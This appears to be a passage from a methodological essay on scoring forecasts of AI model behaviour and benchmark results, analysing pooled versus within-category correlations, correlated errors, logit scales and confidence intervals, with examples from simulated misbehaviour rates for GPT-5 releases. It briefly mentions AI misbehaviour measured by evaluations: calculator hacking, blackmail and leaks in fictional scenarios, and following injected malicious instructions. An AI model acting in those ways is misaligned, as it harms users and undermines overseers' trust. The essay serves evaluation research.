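*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports correlations for a similar English-to-German test. The source-only scorer had a pooled correlation of 0.262, higher than the 0.149 for BLEU, a long-established measure that compares a translation with a human one. The scorer's correlation within source texts was exactly zero. DiIanni and Deutsch propose correlating the differences between translations of the same text, using all the texts at once. If every text has the same number of translations, the result equals r_within.

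Confidence measures have a similar problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests whether a model is more certain when its answer is right. With one measure of certainty, the correct answer had higher certainty than the incorrect one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The figure for all pairs combined is 79.9%, because about 99% of them come from different questions. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence about whether certainty could help someone choose between several answers to one question.

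Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods, according to *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026). The study's main result is therefore the average over separate parts of its test data.

### OpenAI's forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues list simulated and real rates for nine categories of disallowed content in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These 27 forecast–outcome pairs are enough to split a pooled correlation for AI misbehaviour into parts. The correlations below are new calculations from the natural logarithms of those rounded rates.

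| | Simulation | Simulation, without GPT-5.2 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs pooled | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Between category averages | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Within categories | −0.05 | 0.66 | −0.25 |
| Predicted and real changes | 0.60 | 0.78 | – |

The simulation's pooled r of 0.89 comes almost entirely from differences between categories, which account for 91% of the variance in the forecasts and 92% of the variance in the outcomes.

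0.89 = 0.98 × 0.91 − 0.05 × 0.09

With those shares, perfect forecasts of the movements within each category would have raised the pooled r only to 0.98, and getting every movement backwards would have lowered it only to 0.81. The observed 0.89 therefore gives very little evidence about whether the simulation can detect that a category has become more common.

The squared error is much more informative here, because it splits in the same way as the covariance.

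0.38 = 0.10 (bias²) + 0.04 (between categories) + 0.24 (within categories)

Nearly two-thirds of the error is within categories. This within-category error is 0.24, but it would have been 0.11 if the simulation had used its average forecast for each category in all three releases. The variation it predicted between releases therefore made its forecasts less accurate.

The near-zero r_within comes mostly from one release, GPT-5.2. Without it, r_within rises from −0.05 to 0.66, while the pooled r rises only from 0.89 to 0.94. For GPT-5.2, the simulation forecast 6.2 cases of violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 24.9. For self-harm, it forecast 1.3, and the real rate was 5.0. Leaving out the worst release makes the method look better than it is, but it shows that the near-zero r_within depends heavily on which releases are included.

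A correlation of zero within categories is also less bad than it seems. Persistence does worse, because several rates rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4, so the last rate often predicted the next one poorly. Bakdash and Marusich also note that a correlation within groups can be small because the measurements cover a narrow range. The real harassment rate, for instance, stayed between 56 and 70 per 100,000, so there was little change to predict.

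### Did the simulation predict changes?

For each release, Williams and colleagues also simulated the previous model on the same conversations as the new one. The ratio of the two simulated rates predicts how much the real rate will change. Over the 27 cases, the logarithms of the predicted and real ratios have a correlation of 0.60, although r_within is about zero. The following rates of extremism per 100,000 replies show how both can be true.

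| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rate, previous model | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Simulated rate, new model (the forecast) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Real rate, previous model | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Real rate, new model | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The forecast was 1.3 every time, so it contributes nothing to the covariance within categories. But 1.3 was higher than the simulated rate for the previous model the first time, lower the second time and higher the third, and the real rate also rose, fell and then rose again.

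r_within shows whether the forecast rates themselves can be compared across releases, which matters to a developer who publishes a forecast rate for each release. r_within drops if the simulation underestimates the rate for one release but not for another. The correlation of changes shows whether the difference between two models in the simulation matches the difference in real use, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new model will be worse than the old one. Errors shared by both simulated models cancel out in this comparison, as in OpenAI's later method for GPT-5.6 Sol.

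Over the 27 cases, the simulation got the direction of change right 20 times, compared with 16 for OpenAI's challenging prompts. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 12 times, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Persistence always predicts no change, so it can't get the direction right.

The 0.60 is also a pooled figure, covering three releases. Calculated separately, the correlation of changes was 0.76 for GPT-5.1, −0.30 for GPT-5.2 and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Part of the pooled correlation comes from correctly predicting that misbehaviour would generally fall with GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories, and six fell. Subtracting each release's average change lowers the correlation to 0.48.

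A high correlation of changes doesn't guarantee a better forecast of the rate. If we multiply each previous real rate by the simulated ratio, the MSE of the resulting forecasts is 0.56, compared with 0.38 for the original forecasts and 0.75 for persistence. Most of the differences come from a single case, the jump in extremism from 0.1 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. Without that case, the ratio method is slightly better than the original forecasts, with an MSE of 0.37 compared with 0.39, and persistence has an MSE of 0.43.

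### Noise in a shared starting point

Williams and colleagues don't list a simulated rate for the previous model in all 20 GPT-5.4 categories, but we can still measure the predicted and real changes from that model's real rate. The correlation between these changes is 0.39, far below the 0.88 between the predicted and real rates. Excluding calculator hacking, the category with the largest prediction error, raises the correlation between the changes to 0.73.

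These figures need some caution, because the same previous rate enters both changes. Suppose chance made that rate too low in the sample. The forecast would then look like a rise from it, and so would the outcome, even if the forecaster knew nothing. With f, o and b as the logarithms of the forecast, the outcome and the previous rate, the covariance of the changes is

cov(f − b, o − b) = cov(f, o) − cov(f, b) − cov(o, b) + var(b)

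Random error in b increases the last term. If all three numbers were unrelated and equally variable, the first three terms would be zero, the variance of each change would be twice var(b), and the correlation would be 0.5.

Karl Pearson described this effect in 1897. He showed that if x, y and z are unrelated but equally variable relative to their means, x/z and y/z have a correlation of about 0.5. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) recounts this result and examines a related mistake, correlating a percentage change with its own starting value. In a study of 47 gum lesions, a correlation of 0.63 would be expected even if percentage improvement were unrelated to starting depth. The observed correlation was only 0.35, so the data suggested that treatment helped deep lesions proportionally less, although the positive correlation seemed to show the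 opposite.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters for GPT-5.4. Sampling gives the log of a rate a variance of about one divided by the number of flagged replies. For the previous rates, that number runs from about two for extremism, where the approximation is poor, to over 500 for fabricated facts. This variance averages about 0.06 over the 20 categories, and the covariance of the changes is 0.19. Removing the sampling noise from the covariance and both variances lowers the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.31, or from 0.73 to about 0.69 without calculator hacking. Most of the correlation therefore remains, but this estimate doesn't cover other errors in the shared rate, such as those from an unusual few weeks of conversations.

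The 27-case calculation avoids most of the problem, because the predicted change starts from a simulated rate and the real change from a measured one. Some shared noise could remain if both rates for the previous model come from the same conversations. For the nine categories in both calculations, the correlation for GPT-5.4 is 0.83 when the predicted change starts from the simulated rate and 0.74 when it starts from the measured one. The method with less shared noise therefore does at least as well, but nine categories are too few to show that it does better.

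### When knowing the tasks is the achievement

Some differences between tasks are hard to predict. In the island example, a forecaster could look up the average temperatures, but one who correctly predicts which island will be warmer without such records has shown skill.

A new kind of misbehaviour has no past rate to forecast from. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could not have predicted it with a persistence forecast. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an automated search of their simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. For a new category, the developer most needs to know whether to expect one case in a million replies or one in a thousand, and r_between is the relevant evidence. The simulation's 0.98 is encouraging because the simulated rates came from running the new model, without using the categories' past rates. But all nine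 categories were disallowed content, and the later 21-fold miss on calculator hacking suggests that the result may not extend to behaviour that depends on tools.

Outside evaluators are in a similar position with every category, because they can't see a developer's past rates. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made from public WildChat conversations still gave a rough idea of which problems were common. They were less useful for comparing models. They were right about which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which problems to investigate first, but should be wary of using them to rank models.

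The same reasoning applies to the benchmark scores that Park and colleagues asked language models to predict from written descriptions. Before anyone has run a benchmark, there are no earlier scores to use, so the whole task is to judge how hard it will be. Once several models have been tested on it, everyone can see their scores, and a forecaster should have to predict better than those scores alone would allow.

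Perrella and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument for pooling in translation. Only a pooled comparison tests whether a scorer can tell a good translation from a bad one when the two come from different texts. That ability matters to someone deciding which pages of a long document need a human editor. The researchers' source-only scorer might help with that decision, since difficult passages usually contain more mistakes, but it would be useless for choosing between two translations of the same page.

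## Can error be assigned to parts when tasks are correlated?

Forecast errors on different tasks are often correlated. If a new AI model is much stronger than expected, it will probably beat the forecasts in mathematics, coding and science. Murphy's decomposition and similar ones are algebraic identities, so the parts still add up to the score however closely the tasks are related.

When tasks share errors, or when scores have a floor and a ceiling, a large bias does not necessarily mean that the forecaster will miss in the same direction next time, and a low standard-deviation ratio does not necessarily mean that the forecaster is too cautious.

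### A shared error can look like bias

Suppose someone forecasts one model's scores on 20 tasks and has no general tendency to be too high or too low. Each error is the sum of two random parts, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. One part comes from misjudging how strong the model is, so it is the same for all 20 tasks. The other differs from task to task.

The measured bias is the average of the 20 errors. Averaging shrinks the task-specific part but leaves the shared part at full size.

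SD of the measured bias = √(5² + 5²/20) = 5.1

If the errors on the 20 tasks were just as large but independent, their mean would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Because they are correlated, squared bias makes up 26 of an MSE of 50 on average, even though the forecaster's errors would average zero over many models. An ordinary significance test doesn't help. The 20 errors scatter around their mean by only about 5 points, which suggests a standard error of 5/√20 = 1.1 points for the bias. As a result, a t-test at the 5% level would wrongly find a bias about 65% of the time.

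The effective number of tasks measures how much evidence the 20 errors really contain. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors on two tasks, and the errors are about equally large, then

Effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here the shared part has a variance of 25 out of a total of 50, so ρ is 0.5 and the effective number is 20/10.5 = 1.9. Adding more tasks would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

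In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for four benchmarks were 6.6 points too low on average, but all four outcomes came from 2025. The forecasters may habitually expect too little progress, or 2025 may have been an unusually fast year. More benchmarks from that year could not show which explanation is right.

Forecasts for several models can. Here are some invented errors, in points, for three models on three tasks.

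| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Model 2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the first model's results would find a bias of 7 points, which accounts for 91% of the mean squared error (MSE). With all three models, the MSE splits into four parts.

25 = 1 (bias²) + 20.7 (between models) + 2.7 (between tasks) + 0.7 (remainder)

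The overall bias is only one point. Most of the error comes from overestimating the general strength of some models and underestimating that of others, so subtracting seven points from the next forecast would be a mistake.

This remedy needs many models. The three model averages differ so much that the overall bias of 1 has a standard error of 3.2 points. Models are also not independent of each other. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) describes research on hundreds of models, which found that they often give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Many of the more than 4,000 entries on one public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *AI Cartography*). The formula for the effective number applies to models too, so ten releases from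 one developer may count as only two or three independent ones. If a surprise affects every model released in a year, only forecasts from other years can separate it from bias.

### How closely do AI scores move together?

Published scores give a rough estimate of ρ. Across more than a dozen benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on another. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI warns that long time spans inflate these figures, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test.

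Principal component analysis summarises many such correlations at once. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second explains barely more variance than it would in random data. Models score high on it if they are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

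Other studies also find a dominant first component, but its size varies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten standard benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed a large collection of answers to benchmark questions. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity, and *CogBattery* (2026) gives models tasks from cognitive psychology. The last column of the table gives the number of components that stand out from random data.

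| Study | Models | Variance in first component | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 81.5% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | – | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 39% | 2 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. With only five benchmarks, the first component would capture at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. *AGC-Bench* also first averages its tests within six creative fields, which removes some noise. Even so, *CogBattery*'s low figure suggests that the strength of the general factor depends on which tasks are chosen.

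Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this common factor. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives each model one capability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α.

Predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. Its errors followed a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

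Epoch AI also publishes the curves that convert an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark. Someone using them to forecast a new model's results would need to guess only one number, C, and an error in that guess would affect every benchmark, though the effect in percentage points would vary. An underestimate of half a unit on the log-odds scale turns a true score of 62% into a forecast of 50%, but a true score of 97% into a forecast of 95%.

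### From correlated scores to correlated errors

Scores can be correlated even when forecast errors are not. A forecaster who judged each model's general strength perfectly would make errors only in the benchmark-specific parts of the scores, and those errors might be unrelated. To find ρ, we need the correlations between the forecast errors.

For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept the differences between the scores and the line. These differences approximate the errors of someone who forecasts from the release date alone. They were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71.

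The effective number of tasks is therefore 5/(1 + 4 × 0.71) = 1.3. Forty benchmarks with the same average correlation would raise it only to 1.4. These figures are rough because Krakauer had 19 models and fitted the lines to the same scores. They are probably also too pessimistic for a well-informed forecaster, who would know more about a model than its date.

Krakauer reports a different measure, effective dimensionality, which is 1.6 after removing the time trend. It is the square of the sum of the components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation ρ, it would equal n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²), which is larger than the effective number of tasks because ρ is squared. Effective dimensionality measures how many separate directions the scores vary in, so it shouldn't be used to calculate the uncertainty of a bias.

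Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the correlation. A single underlying ability might make models better at everything, or developers might be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case past correlations could be a poor guide to future forecast errors, because a developer could change priorities. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the second explanation.

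### Do safety scores follow capability?

The safety results in an AI evaluation report may or may not share the general factor. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models. They used the first component of 12 capability benchmarks as each model's capability score, then calculated its rank correlation with safety scores. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. It was −0.67 for resisting sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they prefer. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the research, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

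One of their results shows that splitting a score can be useful, because one part can be nearly free of the general factor even when the whole score is not. Across the chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, so it measured little else. The calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. This error is the square root of the reliability term in Murphy's 1973 split, calculated from each model's confidence in its chosen answer.

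Later studies mostly find a weak or inconsistent link between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

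In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the capability of about 20 models with two knowledge tests. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting attempts to bypass safety training. When they enlarged the set to about 40 models, the last two correlations rose to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain both increases.

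Safety tests also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, InjecAgent, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks. The correlations between them were 0.30, 0.02 and −0.33, which average almost zero. If forecast errors followed the same pattern, the three safety tests would count as three independent tests, while Krakauer's five capability benchmarks count as 1.3. Some of the conflict may come from the scoring, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weaker models.

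A forecaster who has underestimated a model's mathematics score has good reason to raise the forecast for its science score, but little reason to change the forecasts for its safety tests. A single bias calculated over both capability and safety tests would be hard to interpret.

### Cross terms in an averaged score

Many readers care most about an average or index over several tasks. Its error includes cross terms, which depend on two tasks at once and belong to neither alone. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two tasks. The forecast errors have no bias, standard deviations of 10 and 4, and a correlation of −0.8. The variance of the index's error is then

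(10² + 4² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 4)/4 = 25 + 4 − 16 = 13

The first task contributes 25 and the second contributes 4. The cross term is −16 because the two errors partly cancel.

A common convention is to give each task half of the cross term, or −8, which makes the first task's share 17 and the second's −4. This follows from the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a joint result, which averages each participant's contribution over every possible order. Eliminating the first task's error lowers the variance by 9 (from 13 to 4) if it is eliminated first and by 25 (from 25 to 0) if it is eliminated last, so its average contribution is 17. Eliminating the second task's error raises the variance by 12 (from 13 to 25) if it is eliminated first and lowers it by 4 (from 4 to 0) if it is eliminated last, so its average contribution is −4.

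The shares always add up to the total, and the rule treats both tasks alike. But the second forecast's share of −4 means only that its error offsets part of the first error, not that the forecast is better than perfect. If the second forecast got worse, with the standard deviation of its error rising to 8 and the correlation unchanged, the variance of the index's error would fall from 13 to 9. A developer who rewarded forecasters by these shares could therefore encourage bad forecasts.

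The shares also depend on which other tasks are in the index and how much weight each has. Dividing the cross term in proportion to the tasks' own terms would give shares of 11.2 and 1.8, which look more natural but hide the cancellation. Publishing all three numbers, 25, 4 and −16, is clearer.

With many correlated tasks, the cross terms can make up most of the variance of the average error. In the example with 20 tasks, that variance is 26.25, of which the tasks' own terms contribute only 2.5. Splitting each cross term equally between its two tasks would give every task one-twentieth of the total, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. Splitting the variance into 25 for the shared error and 1.25 for the task-specific errors is more useful, but again requires several models.

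Cross terms disappear if we square each task's error before averaging. For the two-task index, this gives (100 + 16)/2 = 58. This is the usual MSE over tasks, and it suits a reader who needs each forecast to be accurate. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the index forecast, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the index.

### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so the mean and the spread are linked. As forecasts approach 100, they have less room to differ. For a single event coded 0 or 1, the mean outcome ō determines the variance exactly, as ō(1 − ō). No general formula gives the variance of other bounded scores from their mean. Antonio, who studied forecasts of the fraction of an area with rain, varied the mean, the spread and the correlation one at a time, but accepts that in practice they often change together.

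The five task outcomes from earlier were 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. An optimistic forecaster might set the odds of success four times too high on every task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% has odds of 1, and quadrupling them gives odds of 4, or 80%. The five forecasts would then be 72.7, 80, 85.7, 90.3 and 94.1.

| | In percentage points | In logits |
|---|---|---|
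| Bias | 24.6 | 1.39 |
| Standard-deviation ratio | 0.54 | 1 |
| r | 0.99 | 1 |

This forecaster's only fault is excessive optimism, which also makes the forecasts seem to vary far too little when they are measured in percentage points. Logits, the natural logarithms of the odds, avoid this problem because quadrupling the odds adds 1.39 to every logit and leaves the spread unchanged. Subtracting 1.39 from every logit would make the forecasts perfect, but subtracting the bias of 24.6 percentage points from every forecast would still leave an MSE of 45.

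Some AI evaluations already use logits. Epoch AI converted its scores to logits before looking for components, and *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, rates agents on a scale where ten points equal one logit.

The choice of scale also changes results for real forecasts. Here is the split for AI Digest's four median forecasts on both scales. The logit figures are new calculations from the published forecasts and outcomes.

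| | In percentage points | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation ratio | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| r | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Share from bias | 28% | 17% |
| Share from unequal spread | 0% | 3% |
| Share from imperfect correlation | 72% | 80% |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7.1 points too high and the OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low, but in logits the two errors are almost the same size, at 0.55 and 0.57. The SWE-bench forecast of 88% was closer to 100%, where each percentage point is a larger change in the odds.

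This stretching is also the main drawback of logits. On a benchmark with 200 questions, one more correct answer raises a score of 50% by 0.02 logits, but a score of 99% by 0.70. A few ambiguous questions could therefore dominate the squared error for the best models. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no logit. Ho and colleagues also note that the real limits may not be 0% and 100%, because guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options and mistakes in a benchmark can make 100% unattainable. Readers who want to know how many more tasks a model will fail still need the error in percentage points.

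Hydrologists had a related problem with the Kling–Gupta efficiency. River flow can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so a model that overestimates rainfall tends to overestimate both the average flow and its variation. If every flow is 20% too high, the ratio of means and the ratio of standard deviations are both 1.2, and the score penalises one fault twice. In 2012 Harald Kling and two colleagues replaced the ratio of standard deviations with a ratio of coefficients of variation. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the new ratio is 1 in this example.

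Replacing the standard-deviation ratio with the ratio of coefficients of variation works for errors that multiply, but it doesn't suit percentages with a ceiling. For the optimistic forecaster, the standard-deviation ratio of 0.54 is already misleading, and the ratio of coefficients of variation is even lower, at 0.38. If we record the percentage of failures instead of successes, the same forecasts give a ratio of 1.39. The shifted forecaster had exactly the right spread but would get a ratio of 0.87.

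### Removing what the tasks share

One way to deal with correlated tasks is to subtract each task's average, which prevents a mix of easy and hard tasks from producing a high pooled correlation, and each model's average, which removes differences in general strength. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis of a leaderboard with six benchmarks, differences in benchmark difficulty account for 43% of the variance in scores. Up to about 30% of the variance would remain after subtracting both kinds of average. This remainder combines unexplained variation with the tendency of particular kinds of models to do well on particular benchmarks.

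Subtracting each model's average also creates negative correlations. A model's remaining values must add up to zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With n equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs is −1/(n − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks.

After removing the first component from his five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the first component had nearly equal weights on all five benchmarks, so removing it was almost the same as subtracting each model's average score, which would by itself produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The differences between pairs are better evidence of specialised abilities. Two tests of difficult reasoning still had a correlation of 0.59, and a school mathematics test and a coding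 test had one of 0.53.

Principal components of the forecast errors are uncorrelated, so splitting the variance among them leaves no cross terms. For the two-task index, the variance of 13 splits into 10.9 from the first component and 2.1 from the second. But the first component is 0.95 times the first task's error minus 0.32 times the second's, and it is hard to say what that combination represents or what a forecaster should do about it.

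A related method applies the same component weights to the forecasts and the outcomes, then splits each component's error into bias, spread and correlation. The total squared error stays the same, as it did when Subich and colleagues divided weather maps into wavelengths. Unlike wavelengths, which have a physical meaning, the components depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

Components estimated from few models can be unstable. Wang and colleagues analysed five measures on 18 models and found that AgentHarm's weight in the first component changed from 0.33 to −0.10 when they left out Meta's models. In a stricter test, no component stood out from random data. They had earlier seen a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm on seven models, which looked like a trade-off but disappeared with 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at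 least 0.5, positive or negative.

A strong first component is more dependable than the smaller ones. *AGC-Bench* found that its creativity factor stayed stable across repeated draws of 60 of the 83 models. In Krakauer's data, leaving out any one model rotated the first component by less than six degrees. Even Epoch AI's second component, by contrast, was only borderline. For most AI forecasts, subtracting task and model averages is therefore better, because it removes much of the same shared variation and readers can understand what has been removed.

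Another approach comes from climate science, where Zhongfeng Xu and colleagues extended the Taylor diagram in 2016 and 2017 to judge a model on several variables at once, such as temperature, rainfall and wind. They divide each variable by its observed variation and treat the values at each place as a single vector. The typical length of the vectors replaces the standard deviation, and a similarity coefficient replaces r. For AI forecasts, each AI model would correspond to a place and each benchmark to a variable.

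The diagram adds up squared errors over the variables, so it has no cross terms, but its single coefficient can hide large differences between variables. If forecasts have the right spread on two benchmarks, correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 give a coefficient of 0.6, and so do two correlations of 0.6. The method also counts similar benchmarks separately, so if eight of ten test mathematics, mathematics accounts for most of the result. Combining the eight first would correct this, but someone has to decide which benchmarks are similar enough to combine.

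## How many cases do the components need?

The correlation of 0.88 between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts and the observed rates comes from only 20 categories, and another 20 would have given a different number. The bias and the standard-deviation ratio are uncertain for the same reason, and short formulas show roughly how far off each could be.

### Intervals for bias, spread and correlation

Because r can't exceed 1, chance errors can lower a high r more than they can raise it. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting r to a scale on which these errors are roughly normal and equally large for any r.

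z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Before rounding, r is 0.876, so z is 1.357. With 20 pairs, the standard error of z is 1/√17, or 0.243. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of z gives 0.882 to 1.833, which converts back to a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.95 for the correlation.

The bias is an ordinary average, so its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the errors, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. For GPT-5.4, s is 0.80 on the logarithmic scale and the bias is −0.39, with an interval of −0.76 to −0.02. This interval means the forecasts were typically too low by between 2% and 53%.

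For the standard-deviation ratio, it is easier to work with the logarithm.

Standard error of ln(σf/σo) ≈ √[(1 − r²)/(n − 1)]

The ratio of forecast spread to outcome spread has less sampling error when r is high, because a sample of unusually varied tasks then spreads out both the forecasts and the outcomes, and the ratio hardly changes. The ratio is 1.09, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.35, so we can't tell whether the forecasts varied more than the outcomes. The slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts, which would be 1 if there were no conditional bias, is 0.80, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.02.

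Here are the intervals that the same results would have with other numbers of independent pairs, newly calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published.

| Pairs | Bias (−0.39) | Standard-deviation ratio (1.09) | r (0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.96 to 0.18 | 0.80 to 1.49 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| 20 | −0.76 to −0.02 | 0.88 to 1.35 | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| 50 | −0.62 to −0.16 | 0.95 to 1.25 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
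| 100 | −0.55 to −0.23 | 0.99 to 1.20 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| 200 | −0.50 to −0.28 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 0.84 to 0.90 |

Twenty pairs are barely enough to show that the forecasts were too low on average, and more than a hundred would be needed to show that they varied too much. Far fewer pairs are enough to show a bias that hardly differs between cases. In Faghih and colleagues' data, the bias for school mathematics is 5.2 points, with an interval of only 4.7 to 5.7 from 13 models, because rewording lowered every model's score by a similar amount. That interval covers uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of rewordings, which were the same for every model.

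All these formulas assume independent pairs. An error that shifts every forecast equally makes the bias less certain but doesn't affect the spread or r, because both are measured from the means. The effective number of tasks, which applies to an average error, therefore can't simply replace n in all three formulas. Families of similar tasks affect the bias, the spread and r. If ten categories each had a near-copy in the table, the copies would repeat the same forecasts, outcomes and errors, so the row for ten pairs would describe the uncertainty better than the row for 20.

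### Noise in each forecast and outcome

Each rate in the GPT-5.4 table is an estimate. If a grader flags K replies and the flagged replies are independent, the count has a standard error of about √K, or 1/√K as a fraction of the count. A small fractional change in a rate is approximately the change in its natural logarithm, so the log rate also has a standard error of about 1/√K. The standard error is about 0.32 for ten flagged replies, or roughly a third in either direction, and 0.10 for a hundred.

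Flagged replies may not be independent. Ten replies provoked by the same user give little more information than one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a similar problem in benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error of the average score was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

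Miller also separates two sources of noise in a benchmark score, the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, randomness in the answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Averaging the scores of six answers to each question would then cut the total variance by five-ninths.

The noise that matters for a forecast depends on what is being forecast. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of such questions. Someone who forecasts a published score is predicting only the first, so the main source of noise is variation in the model's answers from run to run. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a model that gets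 half of them right has a standard error of about 4 points. Under Miller's assumption, variation in the answers alone would give a standard error of about 3 points. Even a forecaster who knew the model's true average on those questions would typically miss the result of a single run by about 3 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from questions and the noise from answers across many benchmarks and pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, noise from the answers usually exceeds noise from the questions, because the same questions are hard for similar models. On HumanEval, comparing two models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers the smallest significant difference between them from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A forecaster predicting which model will score higher therefore can't be blamed for missing a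 three-point difference that another run might reverse.

Small tests need other formulas. The usual 95% intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many cases are roughly normal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer. If a model answers everything correctly, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The 1/√K rule fails in the same way for a category with no flagged replies. For small tests, the paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

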